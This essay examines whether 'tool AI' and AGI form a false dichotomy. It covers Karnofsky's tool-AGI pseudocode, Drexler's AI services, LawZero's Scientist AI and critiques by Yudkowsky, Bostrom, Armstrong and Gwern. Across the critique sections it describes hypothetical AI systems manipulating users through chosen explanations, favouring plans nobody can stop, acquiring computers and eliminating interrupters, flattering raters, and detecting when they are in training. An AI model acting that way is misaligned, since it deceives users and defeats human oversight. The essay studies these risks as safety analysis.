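# Is the distinction between tool AI and AGI a false dichotomy?

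## What "tool AI" and "AGI" mean, and when a dichotomy is false

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that supplies information or does bounded work for a person, who then decides what to do with the result. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions conflict. Some researchers and campaigners argue that humanity should build tool AI but not AGI. Critics reply that the choice is false because one system can be both, useful tools turn into agents, or "AGI" has no fixed meaning.

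The proposal has current advocates. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, puts it most bluntly in its newsletter *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI*, which promotes the physicist Max Tegmark's case for building "Tool AI, not artificial general intelligence". In *Keep the Future Human*, another physicist, Anthony Aguirre (2025), developed the idea into a programme with legal caps on the computing power used for AI and strict liability for the most dangerous systems. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" and for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Its more than 900 individual signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

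A rule of this kind works only if officials can tell a tool from an AGI when a company presents a system, and if the systems they approve as tools remain tools afterwards. If either condition fails, companies could obey the rule and still build what it was meant to prevent.

### The terms

Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or recognising images, and its developers must retrain it for anything else. General-purpose AI handles a wide range of tasks, including many that its developers never trained it for. The best-known kind is the language model, which is a type of neural network. A neural network is a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the system scores well. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Aguirre argues that predicting text well takes so many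 different abilities that the resulting system is surprisingly general.

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over several steps. A language model alone only produces text. To make an agent of it, engineers surround it with a harness: ordinary software that feeds the model context, runs the actions it asks for and returns the results. Usage varies a good deal here. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition. OpenAI's version stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process. Lassiter and Bent add that people give the same name to a system that merely calls a piece of software and to one that pursues an objective over many steps. (Engineers also say "tool" for any function that a model can call, such as a web search.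 A model that uses tools in this sense may be anything but a tool in the sense of "tool AI".)

AGI is the hardest of these terms to define, and the disagreement that matters most here is whether an AGI must act on its own. OpenAI's charter requires this, defining AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead defines it as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, without mentioning autonomy. A system could meet one definition but not the other. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, it suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science writer George Musser observed that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, but that by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties.

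Superintelligence lies further along. It is AI well beyond the best humans, or groups of humans, across most cognitive tasks.

The term "tool AI" is also ambiguous. According to its entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early argument, it generally refers to an AGI that its makers use as a tool and that has no goal-seeking behaviour of its own. The campaign slogan therefore contrasts tool AI with a category that, in this older usage, included it.

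### Three scales inside one contrast

Much of the confusion comes from treating three separate scales as one. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do or learn. Ability is how well it does them. "Tool" suggests the low end of all three scales and "AGI" the high end, but familiar examples show that real systems don't always rise on all three together, so a single contrast can't describe them well.

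| System | Autonomy | Generality | Level of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Passive: returns a result to the person who pressed the keys | Narrow | Beyond every human at arithmetic |
| Chess program playing online | Acts by itself: picks and plays its moves | Narrow | Beyond every human player at chess |
| Chatbot that only answers | Passive: the reader decides what to do with the answer | General | Uneven: above most people at some tasks, below them at others |
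| Coding agent | Acts by itself: edits files, runs tests, tries again | General | Uneven, with software as its strong suit |

Which of these systems are tools depends on what "tool" means. If a tool is a system that leaves the acting to a person, the calculator and the chatbot qualify. If it is a specialised system, as the contrast with *general* intelligence suggests, the calculator and the chess program do. Only the calculator is a tool in both senses, and few people would call it AI.

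The meaning of "AGI" varies too. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGI, since generality was what mattered. On that view, the chatbot in the table is an AGI. Under OpenAI's definition it cannot be one, however much it knows, because it only answers when asked. Musser similarly separates the remaining two scales by noting that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

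*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, grades autonomy separately from generality and performance. Systems are either narrow or general, and their performance is rated against adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent" means at least the median, "Expert" the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. The chess program Stockfish is rated narrow and superhuman. The chatbots of 2023 are rated general but only "Emerging", the lowest level, because they were competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other things. The autonomy scale runs from no AI, through "AI as a Tool", where a person fully controls the task and hands over routine parts of it, to "AI as an Agent", which is fully autonomous.

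In this scheme a system can be both a tool and an AGI, because "AGI" describes what it can do and "tool" describes how much autonomy it is given. Morris and colleagues state that people may develop an AGI and decide not to deploy it autonomously. A later comparison of definitions, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), rates the scheme highly for making the role of autonomy explicit. It is less favorable about other features, because the scheme has no settled process for revising the levels and the choice of tests remains tied to the laboratory that wrote them.

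Autonomy and generality seem to vary separately in practice as well as in theory. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) graded four real systems on both scales from 0 to 5. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, scored 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. A Waymo self-driving car scored 4 and 2, ChatGPT-3.5 scored 2 and 3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to software tools scored 3 and 3. The car is the most autonomous of the four but less general than either language model. These grades are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own judgements, and they concede that the field has no standard way to measure autonomy. Still, it would take large errors to reverse the order, and nobody is likely to argue that a self-driving car has a wider range than a chatbot.

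The same work also finds that a system's profile is not fixed, which makes it harder to sort systems into categories. Giving one underlying model a web browser, a memory or a connection to other software can change its grades greatly, because the software around the model determines what its text can set in motion. The comparison between ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude does not itself demonstrate this, since the two are different models. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make independently of capability, and concludes that evaluators should measure the two separately. At present, evaluators rely mainly on capability benchmarks, which show how able a system is but very little about whether it is a tool.

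Separate scales can still move together. Morris and colleagues describe higher levels of autonomy as "unlocked" by progress in ability. Nobody hands a long task to a system that keeps making mistakes, and an assistant that works alone needs to know when to ask for help. But they insist that ability does not *determine* autonomy. Whether commercial pressure or training determines autonomy in practice is a separate dispute that cannot be settled by definitions.

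Ability is also hard to capture in a single number. *A Definition of AGI* divides it into ten equally weighted components drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, and finds current AI narrower than a well-educated person overall but far smarter on some tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a successor to the DeepMind scheme, likewise proposes a taxonomy of human cognition for an AGI to match. Checking whether an AI is "as capable as a person" therefore requires specifying which tasks and which people.

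Separating these scales helps in reading policy proposals, because limits that sound alike often apply to different ones. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting ability, calling for AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* also has a clause on superintelligence, but several of its other clauses limit autonomy. They would ban systems that can replicate themselves or resist shutdown, and require independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system whose controllability is in doubt. A very able system that only answers questions could exceed a limit on ability while satisfying the limits on autonomy, and a mediocre agent that copies itself from server to server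 would do the reverse.

### Exclusive, exhaustive, stable

A dichotomy puts everything into exactly one of two groups, as whole numbers are either odd or even. Asking whether "tool AI or AGI" is a false dichotomy therefore means asking at least whether an AI system could be both and whether one could be neither. The policy debate adds another question.

Whether one system can be both a tool and an AGI depends on how the terms are defined. If "tool" means passive and "AGI" means general and capable, a sufficiently good chatbot is both, and "build tools, not AGI" is contradictory advice about it. If the definition of AGI includes autonomy, as it does in OpenAI's charter, no passive system counts as AGI, and the two options are exclusive by definition.

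The repair just described leaves some systems in neither category, so the two are not exhaustive. If a tool must be passive and an AGI must be autonomous, general and highly able, then the chess program playing online, the self-driving car and a clumsy coding agent are all neither. The stricter the two definitions become, the more systems fit neither. People who call a dichotomy false most often mean that someone has presented two options as if there were no others. For a policy, this may be a modest problem. "Build tools, not AGI" can be sound advice even though it gives no guidance about self-driving cars, but someone will have to supply that guidance.

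The division between tools and agents may not be stable. An engineer can turn a chatbot into a coding agent in a few hours by connecting it to a harness, without changing the model's weights. Some writers fear that a system could also acquire its own goals as developers train it to be more useful, which would be harder to see. The difference matters for enforcement because a law can more easily forbid attaching a harness than forbid a side effect of training.

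A distinction can be valid even if things on one side of it tend to move to the other. Ice and liquid water are different things, even though ice melts. But a merchant told to ship only ice will fail in a warm climate without refrigeration. Similarly, tool AI and AGI might be entirely distinct at any given moment, yet the advice to build only tool AI might still be useless if tools reliably turned into AGI. Or the advice might be good but require some way to keep tools from becoming AGI.

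A dichotomy also isn't false merely because it divides a continuum. Aguirre says the categories in *Keep the Future Human* mark points along continuous spectra, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say much the same about generality. Speed is continuous too, but speed limits work because everyone agrees on what speed is and police can measure it. Neither is yet true of autonomy or generality.

Four views recur in the debate. Holden Karnofsky, who coined the term "tool AI", held that developers could build even a general AI as a tool, which works out an answer and shows it to a person instead of acting on it. Others argue that capable tools become agents, whatever their makers intended. Aguirre would rule out only systems that are highly autonomous, very general and superhumanly able all at once. The fourth view is that tool and agent are two uses of the same system, so the real decision is what people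 connect a model to and how much they let it do unsupervised.

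## The view that a general AI can be built as a tool

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to make future AI "Friendly" by giving it the right goals. His second objection, reprinted in a forum post as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute assumed any AGI would be an agent. Karnofsky thought an AGI could just as well be a tool.

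Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does. It scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A user who dislikes the result can change the settings and get another. Researchers often describe an agent by its utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, which the agent tries to make as high as possible. Karnofsky granted that one could fit such a function to the behaviour of Google Maps, as to any behaviour. But the program doesn't act to raise that score, so nothing would lead it to trick the user.

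Karnofsky drew a general distinction from this. An agent uses the data it has to calculate which action would most increase some quantity, then executes that action. A tool makes the same calculation but reports the result to a person, along with the likely effects and the alternatives. Wherever programmers can separate calculation from execution, they can replace execution with reporting. Karnofsky believed they could do this with nearly all existing software. IBM's question-answering system Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could instead have displayed its top candidate answers with a score for each.

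Karnofsky used "tool-AGI" to mean a general AI running in tool mode, and argued that this should be the default picture of how AGI would work. He contrasted tools with agents rather than with AGI, which he thought could be either. He also hoped that a tool-AGI would help make agents safe, since researchers could use it to test a proposed utility function and read the resulting recommendations before building anything that acted on that function.

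Karnofsky also distinguished his proposal from an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The writers he was criticising usually pictured an oracle as an agent that had its own goals and whose keepers hoped to contain it. Karnofsky's tool would not need to be contained because it would have no goals of its own.

### The pseudocode

A year earlier, Karnofsky had worked out the idea by email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to create Skype. The first version in their exchange, published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), is two lines long. It gives a prediction function some data and a hypothetical action, then prints the prediction. Five days later Karnofsky sent a fuller sketch, with six instructions, of what he called the "Google Maps AGI".

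1. `utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input())`. The program reads a person's request and turns it into a scoring rule. Karnofsky assumed it would be about as good as a person at understanding what the speaker wants.
2. `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions`. It goes through a fixed list of actions, one at a time.
3. `$action_outcome = prediction_function($action,$data)`. It forecasts what would happen if someone took the action. The data are fixed too, though there are more of them than any human could process.
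4. `$utility = utility_function($action_outcome)`. It applies the scoring rule to the forecast.
5. `if ($utility > $leading_utility)`. If the score beats the best so far, the program stores the new score and the action that earned it.
6. `report($leading_action)`. Once the list is finished, it displays the winner through an interface like that of Google Maps, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and assumptions.

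This program contains a utility function and searches for the action that scores highest. It is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it searches over forecasts inside the computer and no line of code carries out an action. The scoring rule also lasts only as long as the request. If a programmer replaced `report` with `execute`, the same code would be an agent.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to surpass what people and computers could already do, and he asked Tallinn which part was worrying. Tallinn named the prediction function, and later said that it hid all the potential issues. He asked what guarantees that a system powerful enough to answer an extremely hard question, such as whether a famous mathematical conjecture is true, won't do harm in the process, for instance by taking over more computers to finish the calculation. Karnofsky replied that people estimate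 the consequences of an action without performing it, and that a computer could do the same.

Tallinn was asking about a function whose workings nobody had yet specified, whereas Karnofsky expected people to work out how human prediction operates and then implement it on better hardware, as a formula that turns data into forecasts. Karnofsky found it hard to imagine general intelligence arising from trial and error, which he thought would require a perfect simulation of the real world. If he was right about that, his answer is a good one, because a formula that somebody understands would not seek out computers.

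Tallinn also objected that, even if the tool never behaved strangely, anyone could write a short "master" program that repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries out the answer. His example was a loop that requests the best packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would probably be easy to add. He worried more about a person using the tool to gain control of the world, and he called his own design "enormously dangerous" for that reason. It was safe only in the sense that it would not deceive or act against its user.

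Tallinn eventually summarized Karnofsky's position as three claims: the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create an AGI of another kind. Tallinn gave this less than a 10% chance simply because all three claims had to be true, and probably less than 1% after weighing other evidence. Karnofsky said that the summary wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough.

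### Self-improvement, data and the race for power

Karnofsky's 2012 essay answers three replies that he had often met in conversation.

Karnofsky doubted two common expectations: that AGI would come from a program that rewrites its own code, and that this process would end in an agent. He argued that self-improving algorithms had not led to many "explosions" so far, and that programmers could run a tool through a self-improvement process that stopped after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of intelligence, and produced another tool. Any program capable of this kind of self-improvement would also probably already be a powerful tool-AGI, so its owners could get most of the benefits without letting it rewrite its own code.

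A second worry was that scoring options requires information, and gathering information is an action. Karnofsky's tool would treat its data as fixed, except perhaps for a few safe, pre-approved actions such as running a Google search. If more data would help, the tool would report what to collect and why. People could later drop some review steps once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. This concession matters more than he allowed, because every dropped step makes the system more autonomous, and after some years it might be a tool in name only.

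The third reply was that developers would choose agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky answered that a programmer reckless enough to do so would be unlikely to slow down to apply the institute's theory of Friendliness. He saw the remedy as security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This answer has some force as a criticism of the institute, but it is a much weaker defence of tools, because safety then depends on whoever is supposed to stop the launches. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the institute attacked the pseudocode itself in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, and the essayist Gwern Branwen later argued that agents would outperform tools.

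### Separating choosing from acting in a language model

Language models, which arrived after this exchange, are a good test of Karnofsky's claim that programmers can separate the two steps. Half of the claim holds up well, because the model only writes commands and the harness runs them. An engineer can make the harness display each command and wait for approval, or leave out the ability to run commands. This swaps `execute` for `report` and takes a few lines of code.

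A language model's choices are harder to inspect than those of Karnofsky's program, where a reader can point to the list of actions and to the forecast and score for each. A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text, which are words or fragments of words, and at every step it assigns a probability to each piece in its vocabulary. These probabilities measure how suitable each piece is as the next one, and they contain no forecast of what would happen if somebody took the advice. Nor could a program list whole plans and score them all, as `$all_possible_actions` suggests. With a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces, the number of possible texts just 100 pieces long is a 1 followed by 500 zeros. The network somehow narrows these down to the text that appears, and engineers cannot simply print out how it does so.

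*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a chess program that searches explicitly through a tree of moves with a neural network that proposes a move at once. The network also plans, in a sense, but only implicitly. A programmer can inspect the tree, but whatever does the planning in the network is spread through the numbers that training has adjusted. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering adds some explicit steps, but the same kind of network produces each of them.

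Users can ask a chatbot for five options with a score for each, but the list is more text from the same process and may not match whatever led the model to favour one option. Researchers call a general form of this problem "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a system to report what it internally represents as true when its training has only taught it what people would say. Engineers can also have a model draft many plans and a second program score them, which makes the options and their scores visible again. However, this doesn't reveal plans the model never drafted, and the scorer is often another neural network.

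Training has also changed the reporting step, which Karnofsky treated as harmless. He saw "no reason to expect intentional trickery" when a tool displays its results. His `report` is fixed code, and nothing selects its wording for its effect on the reader. But chatbot developers use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different answers and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. The reward depends on which answers human raters prefer. Training therefore optimises the report for its effect on people, and flattery is one familiar result. This gives at least some reason to expect a chatbot to put pleasing people ahead of informing them, even if it can do nothing except answer.

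Karnofsky had allowed for a result like this. He was "not highly confident" that intelligence consists of separable steps, and he acknowledged that some routes to AGI, such as a "black box" copy of a human mind, might rule out a tool mode. Language models do not rule it out, because people can still decide whether to carry out what a model proposes. But without the readable calculation, they have much less information on which to base that decision.

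### Drexler's services

In a later proposal, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, described a world of "comprehensive AI services", in which AI systems are defined by the tasks they perform for people. This proposal does not require anyone to read the calculation. Together, the services could do almost anything at a superhuman level, including develop new services. The collection as a whole would have general intelligence, and no single system in it would need long-term goals.

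A translation system, for example, takes in a text, produces a translation, and stops. It might translate better if it had a deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, perhaps more than any human has. But if developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will use its computation to translate. Self-preservation and gathering resources are useful mainly to a system with open-ended goals about the distant future, and they add little to a task that ends when the document is translated. Drexler concluded that very broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow task.

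The same reasoning applies to AI research, where many people had feared a single system that rewrites itself faster and faster. Drexler divided research into tasks such as interpreting a request, suggesting a design, building and testing the system, monitoring it in use and upgrading it. If companies automate these tasks one after another, AI technology speeds up its own improvement even though no individual system modifies itself. A translation service doesn't need to include the tools for building AI, and developers can test each finished product before they release it. This answers the self-improvement objection more fully than Karnofsky did, because it removes the need for a self-improving program instead of setting a point at which the program stops.

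Drexler expected neural networks to remain opaque. He proposed controlling them from the outside by limiting what information each component receives, how much computing power it has, which other components it can communicate with and whether it can change. To discourage manipulative reports, he proposed training an adviser on how each option would turn out *if the client chose it*. Training it on how things actually turn out for the client would reward it for swaying the client's decision. He added that competition may still favour seductive messages.

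Drexler accepted that people will want agents, systems that plan and act, as one kind of product. He disputed only that general ability depends on them. He also listed ways the services could do harm, such as helping someone build a dangerous AGI agent, and wrote that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study. That is a large gap in the proposal, because if a company connects a planning service, an execution service and a monitoring service in a loop, the combination may pursue a goal that none of the three has.

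Developers have since taken a somewhat different path, building a few very general models and selling each for thousands of tasks. Drexler's argument is compatible with this because it limits each system's task but not its knowledge. But when one model can do nearly everything, the limits depend mostly on how a company deploys it, which the company can change very quickly.

### Scientist AI

Karnofsky assumed that software has no motives unless somebody writes them in. Bengio and colleagues worry that training could give language models goals that no one specified, either because the models learn from text written by people, who have goals, or because they then learn from rewards. On this view, a general AI would not lack goals by default, and researchers must deliberately design one that does. Bengio and colleagues call their design Scientist AI.

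They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the ability to act in the world. A Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals and very few affordances. It has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine estimates the probability that a proposed answer to a question is right. The inference machine uses Bayesian averaging over the theories, giving more weight to those that the evidence supports. Suppose two equally plausible theories explain the results of a drug trial equally well, but only one implies that the drug is safe. The machine should then put the probability of safety near 50%, whereas a chatbot might give a confident yes.

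The method also gives the system little room to choose its answers strategically. Given the data and the starting assumptions, each question has a single correct probability. A perfectly trained system would have to give that probability and could not choose a different one to influence the world. Real training only approximates this, but Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer. When a forecast might help cause what it predicts, as with an election, users could ask what the probability would be if the system did not exist.

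Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build such a system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), its most detailed publication so far, is a formal safety argument based on two requirements.

The first requirement concerns the training data. Most texts would be recorded as claims made by a certain source, and the system would estimate separately whether each claim is true. This should lead it to explain what people write instead of imitating them. The second requirement, "consequence invariance", is that training must never favour a version of the predictor because of what happens after people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning towards real-world outcomes, as well as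 choosing between versions by how well they did in deployment. The predictor may still forecast the consequences of its own answers, but training does not reward it for bringing them about.

This design uses a new form of Karnofsky's separation. If the larger system has to act, ordinary code that people can audit carries out the action. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that the risk of harm from giving it exceeds the risk from staying silent by too much. The choosing step is also more readable, because a component called the Explainer proposes relevant statements in plain language and the predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), describes this as a generator "held accountable by a neutral estimator".

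The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible predictors are sorted into bands by how well they score on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts. *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. With invented numbers, if no band had more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training could multiply that share at most a thousandfold, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

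The safety case depends on both *R* and *C* being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, with the predictor repeatedly and consistently underestimating danger. They argue that *C* is modest because nothing in the training signal points towards those errors. These arguments give reasons to expect small values, but nobody has yet measured either one. A critic can still ask whether training for accuracy might accidentally produce a hidden goal. Their reply is that such a goal would show up in the written explanations or produce the pattern of errors just described. The paper concedes that beliefs never put into words could escape this check, so it does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

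Much remains to be built. *Safety from Honesty* states what preparing the data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. LawZero's research page lists papers but no released model, and Be Giant's article, from November 2026, describes the system as one that researchers are still building. One of the listed papers reports experiments, but on existing language models. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed a particular sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers discuss whether models might similarly detect that they are in training, which would matter to anyone who relies on behaviour in training as evidence of safety. For the short term, the 2025 plan was to adapt an existing frontier model into a guardrail for other companies' agents. That would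 be useful, but it would not show that a system without goals can match ordinary language models on all tasks.

Tallinn's "master" program also remains a problem. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and feeding back the results of each action. They rely on guardrails, security and law to prevent this. The 2026 safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the argument, adds that the organisation is currently researching "agentic extensions".

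## The view that capable tools turn into agents

Tallinn's "master" program would turn a tool into an agent deliberately. Other critics think the change could happen without such a program, or that competition would lead somebody to write one. They make three arguments. The first is that a planner powerful enough to be useful may already be acting on the people who read its plans. The second is that having a person approve each plan is slow and expensive, so companies will stop doing it. The third is that a system that can act learns more than one that only watches, so agents will be more intelligent. Writers often combine these arguments, as Gwern does in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, but a reply to one may not answer the others. For example, a perfectly honest tool would still be slower than an agent if a person had to approve everything it proposed.

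### Choosing what to tell the user

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* counted four components in the pseudocode for the "Google Maps AGI" that Karnofsky had named without saying how they would work. The program needs to understand what the user wants, forecast the results of actions, find good plans without trying every possible one, and explain the plan it chooses. Yudkowsky called these components "magical", meaning only that nobody had yet specified them.

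Karnofsky's sketch went through all possible actions, but route planners such as Google Maps use shortcuts instead of checking every route. Some of the faster methods guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best one. On harder problems, the plan chosen depends partly on which plans the search method finds easily, so checking the scoring rule isn't enough to predict what kind of plan will come out.

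Karnofsky had hoped to build the forecasting component by copying human prediction onto better hardware. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They succeeded by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing software that works quite differently from a human brain, not by thinking faster. A planner that outdid human experts would also need to do original research and write its own programs, which would make it much less like a formula that somebody understands.

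Yudkowsky had a different worry about the explaining component. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted. Users could trust such answers without checking them, or programmers could make the user's understanding part of the score. But then the program has to predict how the user would react to each possible explanation and pick the one with the best result. It is choosing an action for its effect on a person, even if that action is only verbal.

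Yudkowsky adapted an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts that the patient would respond to a fatal prognosis by ending their life, so it answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The forecast comes true because the patient reads it, and the disease is gone at no cost. Other scoring rules also have problems. A program that scores answers by how good the outcome is might tell a useful lie, and one that scores them by how happy the user becomes might persuade the user to take drugs.

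In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) concluded that summarising a plan for the people who must approve it is nearly the whole problem. A real plan would be a list of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician or typing a long series of commands, and would not be labelled "cure all diseases" or "kill everyone". The people approving it would depend on the program's account of where the steps led. They could not train the program by picking the best of several summaries, because they would not know what the plans really involved. Armstrong added that a plan people would abandon halfway gets a low score, so the search favours plans that nobody will want to stop, or that nobody can stop in time.

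These dangers depend on what the program is searching for. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 16*, notes for a reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, pointed out that a tool could search for a plan that would work *if somebody carried it out*, instead of a sentence that would work when somebody read it. A plan could then score highly even if it sounded appalling, and disguising it would not raise its score. The user might still overlook a flaw, but the search would not have selected the plan for hiding one. Self-fulfilling forecasts would still be a problem.

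Karnofsky proposed another solution in the comments on Yudkowsky's reply. The program would print its plan using a fixed procedure with no utility function, and answer questions about the plan in the same way. People would examine the output, adjust the program until its plans looked safe, and then carry them out by other means. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful planner might represent the world in terms that no human recognises, in which case a fixed procedure could not print anything readable. Even listing a plan's effects takes judgement. Suppose there are two ways to get someone's grandmother out of a burning house, and one of them destroys her music collection. A program with no information about the value of music may omit this loss, while one that lists every effect will produce a list too long for anyone to read. Karnofsky replied that ordinary software had repeatedly overcome such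 difficulties. He gave the example of Google Maps, which does not work the way he thinks but uses a map to show him what it predicts and why.

Like chatbot developers, YouTube trains a system on how people respond. It once recommended videos by predicting what a person would watch next, then moved to reinforcement learning that takes account of the later consequences of each recommendation. Gwern quotes a 2019 talk in which the work's lead author called it "the largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years" and said that it could lead users "toward a different state". YouTube still only displays a list, and the viewer still decides what to click, but the system is optimised for what the list does to people. This real case is better evidence for the hidden-agent argument than any thought experiment. Gwern suspects that Google Maps is similar, but this assumes that Google tests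 versions of it on users and keeps whatever increases use.

### Plans that nobody foresaw

Bostrom placed the danger earlier, in the search for a plan. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he defined a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", which leaves open whether it might do so anyway. He imagined a programmer who specifies what counts as success and leaves the software to find a solution. Software running a sophisticated search has to plan the search itself, including where to look first, what data to gather and how to use the available computing power. One such plan might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating anybody who could interrupt the search. If the software carried out that plan, it could cause a catastrophe before reporting any results.

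This challenges Karnofsky's separation of calculating from executing, because a long calculation involves actions of its own. Bostrom concluded that the safety of tools might be illusory. If so, building an agent openly would be better, since its programmers could more easily see which criteria would determine its output.

Bostrom's scenario requires a search process that can affect something outside itself. A program that only compares imaginary routes cannot rent a server, however good it gets at comparing them. Engineers can limit what a search process can reach, although a very capable one might find a flaw in the limits. One member of the reading group argued that the danger applies only to opaque methods, such as neural networks, because a person can pause an ordinary problem-solving program and work out its next step. That was a reasonable defence of tools in 2014, but it is much weaker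 now that the most capable systems are neural networks.

Gwern considered Bostrom's worry mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, turned out to imitate agents well. This evidence is suggestive at best, because imitating a schemer on request is very different from scheming unasked. Overall, the hidden-agent argument shows that a tool can be unsafe even if it only gives advice. It does not show that every capable tool is secretly an agent, and Yudkowsky did not claim that it did. He allowed that tool AI might turn out to be the right design, and objected mainly to treating it as the obvious one.

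### The cost of a person in the loop

The economic argument is that programmers keep a person involved only when the person's advice is worth the time and expense, so it doesn't assume any hidden motives. Yudkowsky listed a good deal of software that acts without asking, in reply to Karnofsky's belief that software naturally makes suggestions to people. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders far faster than anyone could approve them. Most of these are small decisions in which a mistake does little harm, so they don't show that companies will let software make large ones. Gwern's argument gives a reason to expect that they will.

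It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If human review takes a share *h* of the original time, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

As *s* grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/*h*. If review takes 50% of the time, perfectly automating everything else can at most double the speed, and if review takes 5%, it can increase the speed at most twentyfold. Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, where a firm that can never more than double its speed is at a crippling disadvantage.

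The law also shows how the benefit of removing the reviewer changes as AI improves. The table uses the example of a job that originally takes 100 minutes, including five minutes of review.

| Speed of the AI | AI's part (minutes) | Review (minutes) | Whole job (minutes) | Extra speed from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 5 | 100 | 1.05 times |
| 10 times faster | 9.5 | 5 | 14.5 | 1.5 times |
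| 100 times faster | 0.95 | 5 | 5.95 | 6.3 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 0.095 | 5 | 5.095 | 54 times |

At first, hardly any company would bother to remove this reviewer. By the last row, review takes 98% of the time, although the reviewer works as fast as before. Companies therefore have more reason to let the tool act alone as it improves.

A company can relieve this pressure without giving up review. It can hire more reviewers and run many jobs at once, although their wages then become the main cost. It can also review only a sample. Checking one job in ten cuts the average review time to half a minute and raises the ceiling from twentyfold to two-hundredfold, but most jobs then go ahead without anyone's approval. The law also implies that review matters less when another step is much slower. If a drug trial takes two years, a week of human review adds about 1% to the total time, so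 the company would gain almost nothing by dropping it.

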